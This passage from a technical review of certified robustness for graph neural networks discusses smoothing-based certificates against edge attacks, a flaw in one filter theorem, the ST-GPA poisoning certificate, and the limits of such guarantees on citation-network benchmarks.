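| Cora-ML, deletions | 78.1 → 48.8 | 79.3 → 61.4 | 81.1 → 66.7 |
| Citeseer, deletions | 70.0 → 51.7 | 73.8 → 60.8 | 73.3 → 65.9 |
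| Pubmed, deletions | 78.8 → 58.7 | 80.0 → 66.2 | 80.0 → 66.9 |

The paper's reported gains of 437% in clean accuracy and 409% in certified accuracy on Cora-ML are relative to the collapsed GCN in the first row. In the deletion rows, where the baseline works, SimAug alone adds 7.5 to 12.6 points of certified accuracy. The high figures for additions probably come more from features than from citations. A real edge is only twice as likely as a missing one to appear in a random copy, so the copies carry little information about which papers cite each other.

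The figures with the filter need recalculating. Lai and colleagues state a theorem that the guarantee survives any filter, but their proof assumes that an attack doesn't change the share of copies that pass. For example, if edge dropping uses β = 0.9 and only 10% of the clean graph's copies pass the filter, all with correct votes, the theorem starts from a vote share of 100% and certifies one added edge. After the attack, 90% of copies lack the new edge and a tenth of these pass, so correct votes come from 9% of all copies. If the network is confidently wrong on the 10% that contain the edge, those copies all pass and the wrong class wins by 10% to 9%.

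The remedy is to keep the excluded copies in the total, as votes for no class, and apply the ordinary bound to the resulting shares. For additions the threshold was only 0.2, so the filter probably excluded few copies and the correction would be small. The threshold was 0.5 for deletions, where the filter also accounts for more of the gain. Until someone redoes the calculation, only the SimAug column has a valid proof.

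### A 2026 certificate that covers poisoning

All the certificates above assume clean training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of vote to certify predictions against changes to the training graph and its labels. Its method, ST-GPA, uses a fixed rule to assign every edge to one of k groups, based on the features of the two nodes it joins. It then trains a separate GNN on each group, and the GNNs vote.

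An attacker who adds or deletes an edge affects only one group and therefore changes at most one vote. If 500 of 800 GNNs choose the leading class and 200 choose the runner-up, overturning the result takes at least 150 changes, since each change can move one vote from the leading class to the runner-up. Exactly 150 such moves produce a tie, which a fixed rule settles. The guarantee is certain because nothing is sampled. To cover label poisoning, the method divides the labels in the same way.

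Dividing a sparse graph leaves each GNN with very little data. On Cora-ML, using more than about 50 groups leaves almost no edges within any group. With 80 groups of labels, each GNN has about 10 labelled papers for seven classes, and the accuracy of the vote falls to about 40%. ST-GPA therefore adds artificial data within each group. To add edges, it trains a first GNN on the group, links nodes that this GNN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the denser graph. To add labels, it spreads the known labels along the edges, then adds the GNN's most confident predictions. The proof still holds because an attacker's change to one group can't affect another.

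Gosch and colleagues also use a network that ignores edges as a baseline for certificates against edge changes, and treat any certified accuracy below the baseline as worthless. On their four citation networks, the baseline's accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 74.0%. On Citeseer it beat an undefended GCN, 70.4% to 67.5%. They report that an earlier certificate for poisoned edges never exceeded the baseline. ST-GPA did, but its clean accuracy was only around 76% when they divided the edges, which leaves a narrow range above the baseline where the certificate is useful.

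By the same standard, AuditVotes looks less impressive. Its 71.2% for 20 added edges on Cora-ML is below the edge-blind network's 74.0%, but that network was trained on more than twice as many labels, so a proper comparison would train both on the same labels.

ST-GPA adds edges on the assumption that linked nodes usually share a class, so it doesn't suit networks where they don't. Creating those edges also takes too much computation on graphs the size of arXiv, although the certificate for labels scales to that size.

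### Changes and errors outside the guarantee

Bahi concludes that certified methods still cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets. The smoothing results above cover changes to at most 10 or 20 edges, while an attack on 5% of the edges in Cora would change 263. For a network with few layers, the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because only changes within reach of a node count towards that node's budget. But a local attacker can make all its changes around a single target, and a certificate for 20 edges guarantees nothing if 21 are changed.

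A certificate also applies only to the kinds of change covered by its proof. AuditVotes allows the attacker to change edges between existing nodes, but not to edit features or add nodes. Scholten and colleagues certify predictions against an attacker who rewrites all the features of a few nodes. They randomly drop edges and hide nodes' features, so a corrupted node can affect the target's prediction in a copy only if its features are visible and the edges connecting it to the target survive. If each edge is dropped and each node's features are hidden with probability 0.5, this happens in 25% of copies for a direct neighbour and 12.5% for a node two steps away along a single path. Their certificate doesn't cover unknown new edges, which could give the corrupted node more routes to the target. Neither certificate covers an attacker who can edit both features and edges.

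A classifier's predictions can be stable but mostly wrong. The unrepaired classifier on Citeseer had 14.7% accuracy at every budget from 0 to 20 edges, so its correct predictions were perfectly stable, but it was still useless. A tester should therefore ask for certified accuracy as well as the share of predictions with a certificate.

A prediction can also be stable when it ought to change. Twenty edges are enough to replace the whole neighbourhood of a typical paper in Cora-ML, so a certificate at that budget may show over-robustness. For deletions, certified accuracy can be checked against the voting classifier's accuracy on nodes with no edges. It can't be higher than that when the budget is at least the target's degree, because the attacker can then remove all of the target's edges.

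An operator has to compute the certificate on the graph they have, which an attacker may already have changed. If the attacker flipped at most k edges, a certificate covering up to k flips still guarantees that the clean graph would have produced the same prediction, because reversing the attack takes at most k flips. A certificate that covers only additions doesn't guarantee this, because restoring the clean graph means deleting the edges the attacker added.
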